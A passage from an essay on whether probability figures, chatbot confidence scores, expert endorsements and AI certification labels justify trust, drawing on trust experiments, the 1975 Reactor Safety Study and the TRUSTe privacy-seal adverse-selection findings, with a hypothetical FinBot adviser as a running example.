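A measured frequency comes from counting how often something happened, as in crash statistics for driverless cars. The accuracy figures in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) are also measured frequencies. The researchers built four models to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again, then tested them on 500 people whose answers they already knew. The models were correct for 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% of those people.

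Counting failures can establish a very low failure rate only after a great many trials. If FinBot advises 3,000 randomly chosen customers and makes no unsuitable recommendations, a statistician can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Supporting a rate of one in a billion this way would take about three billion customers.

A modelled probability is calculated from assumptions about how a system and its surroundings behave. For example, the cautious customer's chance of a large loss rose from 0.7 to 28 in a thousand when the assumed spread of share returns increased from 12% to 20%.

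Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy estimates a 99% chance, while Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, believes the chance is effectively zero. Such estimates can also change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who had chosen to attend a talk and discussion at Harvard about a book on the subject. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% during the event. Among people who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimates, but none of the self-described experts did.

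*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that "objective" probabilities differ from expert opinions only in degree, because most risk calculations depend on somebody's judgement. FinBot's calculation did too, since someone had to choose the 12%. Customers should still want to know where a figure came from, so that they can ask whether a count covered people like them or what a calculation assumed.

### Why a one-in-a-billion risk may really be one in a million

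Suppose a report calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The reader wants the overall chance, which includes the possibility of a mistake:

P(failure) = P(failure | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

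In one example, the reported probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, based on an argument that looks solid and has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is therefore one in a million. Adding the chance that the argument is sound and a catastrophe happens anyway, about one in a billion, brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

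Almost all of this risk comes from the possible mistake. The total would still be about one in a million if the calculation gave one in a trillion, or even if there were a proof that failure was impossible. Someone who finds one in a trillion far more reassuring than one in a billion is therefore responding to a difference that hardly affects her risk.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Mistakes can enter through the theory (for FinBot, perhaps the bell curve), the model that applies the theory to a particular case (the 12% spread), or the arithmetic (the sum). If each has a 99% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the whole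 argument has a 97% chance of being sound.

The correction can matter even for less extreme risks. If there is a 3% chance that FinBot's argument is flawed, and the risk in that case is 28 in a thousand, the customer's overall chance of a large loss is about 1.5 in a thousand, roughly twice the stated figure. The risk if the argument is flawed is usually the most uncertain number in the formula, so the corrected total is only a rough estimate.

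When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, Ord and colleagues expect unknown mistakes to make the true risk higher, because almost any other figure would be higher. They accept that in general such mistakes could just as easily make it lower. They add that a second argument can reduce the problem. If that argument also gives one in a billion, has its own one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and shares no assumptions with the first, both will be flawed only once in a million cases. The total estimated risk then falls to about two in a billion.

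Physicists have quoted far smaller figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at a conference in Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^-40. Such a disaster may well be impossible, but no one can be that sure an argument in physics contains no mistake.

The same limit applies to safety cases for AI. In the illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, even a one-in-ten-million chance per year that a system causes at least 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. Suppose the yearly risk is zero if a developer's safety argument is sound and one in a thousand if it is flawed. To keep the overall risk below one in ten million, the chance that the argument is flawed must be less than one in 10,000. No single argument about a frontier model comes close to that reliability today, since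 even the companies that build these models understand them poorly.

### Stated accuracy and experience

People respond to stated accuracy when they can use it. In their first experiment, Yin and colleagues asked 1,994 people online to predict the outcomes of 40 speed dates. Each time, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some had read that their model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and the rest saw no figure. The models with these four accuracies made the same predictions for all 40 dates, so everyone saw the same advice.

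When participants disagreed with the model, those who had read a stated figure of 90% or 95% switched to its answer more often than the others. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching. The difference between 90% and 95% had no clear effect, so participants may have treated the figures as simply high or low.

Halfway through, participants learned their own score and that the model had been right 80% of the time. After that, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation in switching. Even people who had read that the model was 95% accurate did not follow it less after learning that it had scored 80%. Only 3.4% of participants had done as well as the model, and Yin and colleagues think that people mainly compared it with themselves. This might limit the harm when a system falls short of its advertised accuracy, because it can still be more accurate than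 its users.

A second experiment tested larger gaps between the model's stated accuracy and its performance. When the model had scored only 55%, people no longer followed it more when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%. In a third experiment, people followed the model more if it had scored higher in the first half, whatever its stated accuracy. Stating an accuracy of 90% rather than 50% still had some effect.

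These reactions were broadly reasonable. A model that is 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is no reason to dismiss the claim. A score of 55% is a very good reason to dismiss it, because such a model will get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 attempts. This is some of the best evidence that a stated figure can inform trust, since people first relied on the model in line with its stated accuracy and then adjusted to experience. But the model's mistakes were common enough to show up within 20 predictions, and no customer could check a one-in-a-million failure rate that way.

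### What people make of a chatbot's confidence

Some AI systems can attach a confidence figure to each answer. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half the answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. Many screenshots showed the chatbot's confidence as a percentage (85% or 30%), a label or a phrase.

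High confidence raised the perceived accuracy of an answer from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5. This is a very small effect if people understood a stated confidence of 30% as the chance that the answer was right, because they should then have expected it to be wrong. However, the averages also include confidence expressed as labels and phrases, and some participants could judge the answers for themselves.

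People may also have understood the figure differently from one another. In interviews with eight users, some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. She could then miss an error and take a dangerous dose, even though the figure was meant to warn her that the answer might be wrong.

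When participants learned whether the answer was correct, their trust rose by 0.45 points if it was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Mistakes reduced trust somewhat more when the chatbot had seemed confident. This is modest evidence that mistakes do more harm to trust when they violate expectations, an effect the FinBot experiment did not find. But even if a stated accuracy of 85% is correct, about three in every 20 answers will be wrong, so one mistake is weak evidence against the stated figure.

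Two papers give better reasons to doubt these scores. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave inflated scores to answers presented as their own, compared with answers presented as a user's. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that the scores also depend on how someone asks for them. A score of 85% is therefore a measured frequency only if someone has counted how often answers with that score are right under the conditions in which people will use the chatbot.

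Claims that compare AI with doctors have larger effects, at least in hypothetical choices. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between pairs of medical visits in which AI would diagnose a rash. AI that was as good as a general practitioner raised the chance of choosing a visit by 19 percentage points compared with AI that was worse than one. AI as good as a specialist raised it by 25 points, and AI better than a specialist by 33. Trust rose similarly, so people responded to the strength of the claim.

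The largest of these effects was nearly three times the 11-point effect of approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. The comparison favors the performance claim, however, because the baseline was AI that performed worse than an ordinary doctor. Describing the AI as better than a specialist, rather than as good as a general practitioner, added 13 points, about as much as the approval did. Respondents also had no reason to question the performance claims, which were part of the scenario. On a real website, the company selling the AI might make those claims.

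### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Developers may leave out the uncertainty in a figure because they fear losing trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In one, participants read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read only that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

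On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 without any statement of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the words. Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly and had no clear effect on trust in its source. The words lowered both kinds of trust more. The researchers then tested a range in a live BBC News article, where it had no detectable effect on trust among the 1,531 participating readers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people.

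The reaction to words may have been sensible, because the range showed that the unemployment figure was probably within 5% of the truth, whereas "somewhat" could mean almost any amount. Averages also hide disagreement among people. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which between 25% and 49% of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

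In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range given with a number. Neither change affected how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. If people react to the existence of a range but ignore its width, they could trust an estimated risk of one in a million as much when the range is one in a billion to one in a thousand as when it is one in two million to one in 500,000.

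These experiments also did not cover the possibility that the whole method was wrong, which matters most for tiny probabilities. People can accept a margin of 5% around an unemployment figure without losing much faith in statisticians, but they might react quite differently if a developer said that its one-in-a-billion figure was really closer to one in a million because the argument might contain a mistake.

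### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1970s the US government told the public that the calculated probability of a nuclear accident was tiny. A 1957 government study had predicted alarming consequences from a worst-case accident but could not estimate how likely one was, as Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*. Counting past accidents could not settle the question because the operating record was too short. By 1975, American commercial reactors of the main type had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, which ruled out only a yearly chance of fuel melting above about 1.5% per reactor.

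The government therefore commissioned a calculation under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team used fault trees, which start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor overheats only if two pumps both fail, and each fails once in every 1,000 times that operators need it. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in a million times. But if a common-cause failure, such as a fire disabling both pumps, happens once in 10,000 times, the real figure is about a hundred times higher.

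The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) came with an executive summary for a wider audience. It compared an American's yearly chance of dying in different kinds of accident:

| Cause of death | Chance per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 | Recorded deaths |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 | Recorded deaths |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 | Recorded deaths |
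| Accidents at 100 nuclear reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 | Calculation |

The last column is not in the original table, which listed the calculated figure directly beneath the recorded ones. The summary explained that the reactor risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured", and that the probabilities in its charts might be wrong by a factor of five either way. A footnote added that the charts comparing deaths counted only those soon after an accident, and the summary discussed later cancers separately. But a reader who looked only at the table could easily have thought that all the figures were equally well established.

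After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to the commission's policy statement of January 1979, the panel could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but thought the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The panel also found that the data were often inadequate and that the study team had been unable to quantify common-cause failures.

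The panel also called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks. But the panel praised the study as a substantial advance, and considered fault trees the best available tool where the data were good enough.

The commission accepted these findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, but it supported wider use of the study's methods. *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, told viewers that some of the reassurance the government "had been peddling" was unfounded. This fairly described the summary, but viewers could have concluded that the whole study was worthless.

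Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misunderstood the problem had cut back the emergency cooling. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the study had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident, and this restored its credibility. The study's analysis of how reactors could fail was useful even though its estimate of total risk was unreliable.

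The accident did not refute the one-in-five-billion figure either, because it caused no immediate deaths. Even a large error in that figure could have left the risk far below that from cars. If the calculation had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being flawed, and the yearly risk in that case was one in 100,000, the total would have been about one in ten million. That is 500 times the published figure but still 2,500 times lower than the risk from motor vehicles.

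But people might also fear things other than immediate death, and the table did not prepare them for a wrecked reactor or for the thousands of families who left their homes. Nobody appears to have run an experiment on how the figure affected trust at the time, so it is unclear how many people it reassured or how many later felt misled.

### When a number informs trust

An independent count of unsuitable recommendations, like the one Anna read, can inform trust in FinBot because the count would rise if FinBot got worse. Suppose a bank instead advertises a one-in-a-billion chance of "critical failure". That figure would change only if someone noticed a problem and revised the calculation. A poor adviser could have the same figure as a good one if their banks made the same optimistic assumptions, so the figure does little to distinguish between them (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

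Such a number would therefore do little more than reassure customers, even if the bank believed it. A calculated probability is more useful when customers also know which harm it covers and what would make it wrong. For example, the bank could tell a cautious customer her chance of a large loss in calm markets and in rough ones, and say that it assumed a bell curve for both figures. She could then compare the two figures and see that her risk depends heavily on the market.

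An expert's degree of belief can also help customers decide how much to trust a system, if they know how far other experts disagree. A company that quoted only LeCun's view of catastrophic risk would reassure people, and one that quoted only Yampolskiy's would frighten them, though neither view is based on a measurement. Quoting both would at least show that experts have not settled the question.

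## Expert endorsements, audits and certification labels

A customer who hears that Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about AI catastrophe has to decide whom to believe. Goldman called this the novice/2-expert problem. The novice has no opinion of her own that she trusts to settle the disagreement, so she needs some way to compare the experts themselves.

Goldman likened her to a juror choosing between two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was really there and how well each one sees. For experts, Goldman listed five kinds of evidence. If an outside firm had certified FinBot, they might look like this:

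| Goldman's source of evidence | What it might be for a certified FinBot |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments for their own views and against their rivals' | The audit report, and the bank's replies to critics |
| Agreement from other experts | A second audit by people who had not seen the first |
| Appraisals of the experts by "meta-experts", including formal credentials | An official body's approval of the certifier |
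| The experts' interests and biases | Who paid for the audit |
| The experts' track records | How often systems that the firm certified went on to harm customers |

A label usually gives customers none of this evidence. They see a verdict and perhaps the issuer's name, and would have to look up the rest.

The arguments would be the hardest part for a novice to use. Goldman separated esoteric statements, whose truth only people in the field can judge, from exoteric ones, which a novice can check at once or later. "The test cases resemble the bank's real customers" is esoteric, while "no cautious customer lost over a tenth of her money last year" is exoteric, because customers might eventually be able to confirm it. Most of an expert's argument is esoteric, and a novice also can't tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

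A listener who can't tell whether experts' answers are right may still learn something from how they argue. Goldman thought that if one expert answers every objection and her rival cannot, this is some sign that she knows more. He gave much less weight to quick and smooth replies, because a coached witness can produce those. Language models can produce them too. A published exchange between a developer and its critics could therefore help lay readers in a way that a label can't, by showing which objections each side can answer.

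*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) gives a more pessimistic account of whether novices can reliably improve their judgements when experts conflict. But the last three kinds of evidence in the table require no knowledge of AI. A customer can understand that the bank paid the certifier, or that the certifier has never refused anyone, if somebody tells her.

### Experiments that disagree about labels

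An auditor checks whether a system meets a set of standards, and a company whose system passes may display a certification label. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed a sample of 302 people that matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated how much they would trust each one. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, developed by a Swiss foundation, and rated the same two systems again as if both had received the label.

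de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments that compared separate groups. Two of them, with 128 and 232 people recruited through social media and direct messages, concerned MyJob, a fictional AI that decides which job applicants get an interview. The largest had 846 participants, chosen to resemble the British population, and also covered an AI that recommends music.

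The table compares their results with those for FinBot's certificate.

| Experiment | Who was compared | Trust without a label | Trust with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss survey, high stakes (0 to 100) | The same people, before and after | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Swiss survey, low stakes (0 to 100) | The same people, before and after | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| British experiment, trust in competence (1 to 7) | Separate groups | 4.27 | 5.06 |
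| FinBot (1 to 5) | Separate groups | 3.16 | 3.06 |

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a result closer to FinBot's. Seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system, but trust increased among people who trusted the issuing institution.

The before-and-after design may have inflated the Swiss results, because participants could guess what the researchers hoped to see and there was no comparison group. But this can't explain the whole disagreement, because de Almeida and colleagues avoided the problem and still found a gain. The gain in the British experiment was about 13% of the scale's width, compared with 9% and 7% in Switzerland.

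The stakes of a decision don't explain how much a label raises trust. In Switzerland, labels seemed to matter more when the stakes were high, but trust in the low-stakes systems started higher and had less room to rise. In both cases, the label closed between 18% and 20% of the gap between initial and complete trust. De Almeida and colleagues compared high and low stakes directly and found no significant difference in the label's effect between AI that judges applications and AI that picks songs.

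The wording shown to participants probably mattered more. In the British experiment, participants read that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria proposed by the European Commission's advisers, and that the label was for "trustworthy AI", before they rated how trustworthy the system was. FinBot's notice included a warning that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. A person who takes both texts at face value should trust the British system more.

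The comparison groups also differed. Britons who saw no label read that the system "has not received a certification label", so the researchers compared a certified system with one that people knew to be uncertified. This may have widened the gap, but it can't account for all of it, because participants in the two smaller experiments read no such statement and the effects were still large. The size of the effect remains uncertain, since the same simple label on the same fictional system raised trust in its competence by about one point out of seven in one of the smaller experiments and by about two in the other.

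The issuer seems to matter too, if Wischnewski and colleagues are right. But people who trust certifying institutions may be more trusting in general, which could explain some of their result. My best guess from these studies is that a label raises trust when people read a confident verdict from a body they respect, and that a clear warning or an issuer they doubt can cancel the gain.

 None of them varied the warning and the issuer separately, so this remains untested.

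Participants also credited certified systems with qualities that the certifier had not examined. De Almeida and colleagues measured emotional trust with statements about integrity and others such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". An audit can establish that a system treats people fairly, but not that it cares about them. In the British experiment, the label raised the emotional trust score from 3.75 to 4.69 out of 7, a gain at least as large as that for competence.

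Proofs are no better in this respect. Participants in a study by Wischnewski and colleagues wanted verification seals more than any other seals they were asked about, but understood them least.

### Grades, and products without a label

A label that a system either has or lacks can't show how good the system is. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a traffic-light label, with red, yellow and green for low, intermediate and high trustworthiness. A hundred people in Germany and Austria each rated 16 fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a label and some without. Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, so a product's appearance could not explain its ratings.

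Trust rose with the grade, as did people's intention to use the product and the price they would pay. Advertising slogans made no difference. This supports premise 3, because people trusted a product more when the label made a stronger claim. The conditions were also close to ideal for a label to affect trust, since participants saw all three colours within minutes, knew almost nothing else about the products, and had no reason to doubt the label. They had read about the criteria behind it but not what a product had to do to get a green light, so they were relying on the grade rather than the evidence for it.

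The format of a verdict, as well as its strength, can affect trust. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 102 people in which labels in words produced more trust than coloured labels that gave the same information about data security and privacy.

De Almeida and colleagues likewise found that people trusted a label more when it listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Customers have some reason to prefer such a label, since it shows them what the certifier looked for. But the longer list may just have looked more thorough, and nobody tested a label that listed seven irrelevant requirements.

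In both of Pfeuffer's experiments, people trusted unlabelled products about as much as yellow ones. She considers this an unjustified bias, but it seems a fair guess when the three grades are equally common and nobody has chosen which products go without a label, as in her later experiment. It becomes a mistake when companies can choose. If there are 30 fridges, ten of each colour, and displaying the label is optional, the makers of red fridges will leave it off, because customers will then treat their fridges as yellow. The makers of yellow fridges gain nothing by displaying it. If they leave it off too, half of the unlabelled fridges are red, and customers trust the unlabelled fridges too much on average. Pfeuffer proposes compulsory labels, which would solve this.

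People become warier when they are told explicitly that a system has no certificate. In the British experiment, those who had seen a certified system rated the competence of an uncertified one at 3.92 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen only uncertified ones. This wariness is reasonable if unsafe systems tend to fail the audit, but it is unfair to the maker of a good system who couldn't afford an audit. Few companies, however, will announce that they have no certificate.

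### What users expect a label to cover, and who they want behind it

The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Outside auditors check each criterion, a committee of experts reviews their report, and the company must fix any problems. The label then lasts three years, with two more audits in that time. This process is more demanding than that of many other seals.

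Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about the label. Eleven thought the security criteria matched what they had in mind, but only two thought so of "fair user interaction". Several wanted a measure of how well the AI performs. One suggested a criterion that the system had been right 99% of the time, "rather than 80%", and some feared a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". An AI that protected patients' records but often misread their scans could apparently earn this label, even though patients might care more about having their scans read correctly.

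The survey showed the same gap. About 81% of participants preferred an AI with the label to one without it, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. Many people seem to want the label even though they know it leaves out something important. That is sensible, because some assurance is better than none, as long as they remember what is missing when they decide how much to rely on the system.

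Interviewees wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they audit. Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked 404 people in the United Kingdom how much they would approve of one type of certifier for eight uses of AI, from allocating social housing to pricing insurance.

| Certifier | Average approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
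| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial outside firm | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

Only the government's leads over the outside firm and the company itself were statistically significant. These leads came from health and public safety. There was no clear preference in finance, so a government certificate might not give FinBot any advantage. The overall preference for government is more notable because trust in government was low in Britain, which is partly why the researchers chose it.

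Oddly, people approved of a company certifying itself as much as they approved of certification by an outside firm. Blösser and Weihrauch suspect that many did not understand the difference. Others may have understood it but assumed that an outside firm would go easy on its paying clients, as some firms have in the past.

### When certified websites were worse

In the early 2000s many websites displayed privacy seals from private certifiers, of which TRUSTe was the best known. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with a seal were safer. He used data from SiteAdvisor, where he sat on the advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also downloaded programs from the sites, installed them on virtual computers, and looked for spyware.

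Edelman's summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, reports that among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measures, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. He reported the finding again in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011).

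Only hundreds of companies had the seal, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site could put the odds that it was trustworthy at about 39 to 1. Seeing the seal should have lowered those odds to about 17.5 to 1, a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.45. Most certified sites were still trustworthy, but anyone who trusted a site more because of its seal was wrong to do so.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's conclusion. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims could be true even if the seal was a bad sign to visitors, because certification could have improved bad sites but still left them worse than average.

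TRUSTe could also have objected that its seal covered privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor measured something else. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts and had a privacy policy that allowed it to share email addresses. After a tester gave it an email address, that address received 485 emails a week. Maxmoolah may have kept every promise that TRUSTe checked, but few visitors would have called it trustworthy.

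That objection doesn't cover every case. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users, despite promising in its privacy policy not to.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which happens when an offer mainly attracts the people the seller least wants. Insurers face it because bad drivers have more reason than good ones to want generous cover. A seal has the same problem if untrustworthy companies are keener to get it than trustworthy ones and the certifier does little to stop them.

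The effect can outweigh a test that favours safe companies. Of 100 investment advisers, let 80 be safe and 20 unsafe. Most of the safe ones already have good reputations, so only 20 of them apply for a certificate, while 16 of the unsafe ones do. The certifier passes every safe applicant and rejects a quarter of the unsafe ones. It certifies 20 safe advisers and 12 unsafe ones, so 63% of certified advisers are safe, compared with 88% of the rest. The likelihood ratio has two parts:

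likelihood ratio = (share of safe advisers that apply ÷ share of unsafe advisers that apply) × (pass rate of safe applicants ÷ pass rate of unsafe applicants)

In this case the ratio is (25% ÷ 80%) × (100% ÷ 75%), or about 0.42. The certifier would have to reject more than two-thirds of unsafe applicants for its certificate to be evidence of safety.

If customers understood this, they would ignore the seal and companies would stop paying for it. Yet hundreds of companies renewed TRUSTe's seal every year. Edelman points out that a company can show a seal to randomly chosen visitors and measure whether more of them register, so the renewals suggest that seals did win customers. This evidence is indirect, but unlike most experiments with AI labels, it comes from real decisions. It suggests that people can rely more on a site because of its seal (premise 2) even when premise 1 fails.

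Edelman offers two reasons why customers might not notice that a seal is unreliable. Some may never check whether seals mean anything. Others may learn slowly, so a certifier that starts with reputable members, as TRUSTe did, can use their reputation to sell seals to worse companies for years.

### When customers stop believing seals

Some customers do recognize that seals can be unreliable. In *Why so skeptical?*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) describe a survey in which some people trusted a website less when it displayed a seal. They also report that the US Federal Trade Commission fined TRUSTe $200,000 for letting more than 1,000 websites show its seal without adequately checking that they met its standards.

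In an online experiment with 757 people, Lins and colleagues found that people became more sceptical when a seal seemed unreliable or its issuer lacked credibility. Sceptical people trusted the website less and felt less protected, and many suspected that the company was trying to manipulate them. A weak seal can therefore reduce trust in a company, but only if customers recognise that it is weak.

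This sort of scepticism would be useful if people could tell which seals deserve it, but often they can't. Companies have displayed fake seals, and three-quarters of the people in the password-manager survey approved of a certifier that did not exist. If customers instead doubted all seals equally, a bank would gain no trust by passing a strict audit.

### What makes an endorsement informative

Certifiers can do better than TRUSTe did. BBBOnline, a rival with somewhat stricter requirements, issued a seal that Edelman found to have positive but limited value. A certifier can improve its certificate by making its tests stricter or by changing who applies. The table uses the same 100 advisers and shows what share of the certified ones are safe.

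| | Certifier rejects a quarter of unsafe applicants | Certifier rejects nine-tenths of them |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary: 20 safe and 16 unsafe advisers apply | 63% | 93% |
| Compulsory: all 100 apply | 84% | 98% |

If the weak test is compulsory, a certificate becomes a mildly good sign instead of a bad one, since 80% of all the advisers are safe. Making the test strict helps more. If the law also bans uncertified advisers from the market, customers are protected even if they never notice the certificate. Scharowski and colleagues mention proposals for voluntary labels on lower-risk AI. Because companies could choose whether to seek these labels, their value would depend heavily on how strict the test is.

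Certifiers also need to be able to refuse certification without losing income. TRUSTe was paid by the companies it certified, so higher standards would have cost it money. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Paying certifiers through a common fund, or having a regulator choose and pay them, would weaken the incentive to be lenient, though they could still be careless or incompetent.

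As with claims of proof, customers need to know what the certifier examined. A narrow statement about FinBot's limit on shares may win less trust than "certified for trustworthy AI", and it should, because it gives people less reason to think the whole system is safe.

Customers could judge the certifier if it published the evidence that Goldman asked for: who pays it, how many applicants it rejects, which certificates it has withdrawn, and how often the systems it approved went on to cause harm. A high rejection rate alone would prove little, since the certifier might be rejecting the wrong applicants. The record of later harm is more useful, because most customers could understand it without knowing how the auditors reached their verdicts. But no such record exists yet for a new kind of AI system, so customers would have to rely on the certifier's record with older systems, which may have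 failed in different ways.

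## Whether trust follows how well the system performs

A new AI system has no record of harm for a certifier to publish, but its users can see some of what it does. Premise 4 requires them to rely on the system as much as its performance warrants and to correct their reliance when it fails. The speed-dating and FinBot experiments showed that performance affects trust, but trust can change and still be too high or too low. A safety notice might help or hinder the correction.

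### When a certified system performs badly

OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* is a vendor's summary of a 2026 experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The systems varied in reliability, and only some had a certificate. Before using a system, people trusted it more if it was certified (3.53 against 3.19). They also reported watching less closely for mistakes (3.67 against 3.87), which could make them slower to notice that a system was failing.

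Once people had used the system, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance, and reliability was the best predictor of both. This offers some support for premise 4, since it suggests that people don't keep trusting a bad system just because someone certified it.

A certified system that performed badly also fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one, and this disappointment lowered trust. The FinBot experiment had found no clear sign of such an effect. A larger drop in trust can still be fair to the certified system. Suppose one person expects an AI to be right 90% of the time because it is certified, and another expects 70% from an uncertified one. If each AI is right 60% of the time, both people should lower their estimates to 60%, a drop of 30 points for the first and 10 for the second. The larger drop would be unfair only if the first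 person ended up below 60%, and OwnYourAI does not give the figures needed to check this.

More surprisingly, the certificate helped people follow correct advice, especially from unreliable systems. The measure behind this finding, relative AI reliance, is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's was right. But this rate would also rise if a certificate made people follow all advice more often, and they would then give up more of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong. A certificate improves reliance only if the added correct switches outweigh the added mistaken ones, and the summary reports only the correct switches.

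### Mistakes that users can check

Users are most likely to correct their trust when they can compare the system's answers with something else. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), gave 218 people the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. An algorithm scored how well each applicant fitted the job. Three of the scores agreed with ratings from a small group of graduate students in occupational psychology, and the other three were 40% too low. Participants then gave their own ratings.

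| | Accurate scores | Scores that were too low |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Perceived competence of the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| How unexpected the score was (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Distance between the score and the participant's rating (out of 100) | 14.7 | 26.9 |

Participants noticed a problem, trusted the algorithm less and moved further from its scores. But their opinion of its competence fell by less than 0.2 points when its scores went from accurate to badly wrong, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense. The low scores also lowered participants' own ratings, so the applicants were still disadvantaged.

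Surprise at the scores statistically accounted for the whole difference in trust and about 43% of the difference in behaviour. This fits the idea that failures lower trust by violating expectations, but doesn't prove it. Participants answered one question about surprise and one about trust straight after each rating, and someone who disliked a score could easily have given unfavourable answers to both. Hunsicker and colleagues also chose this analysis after registering a different one.

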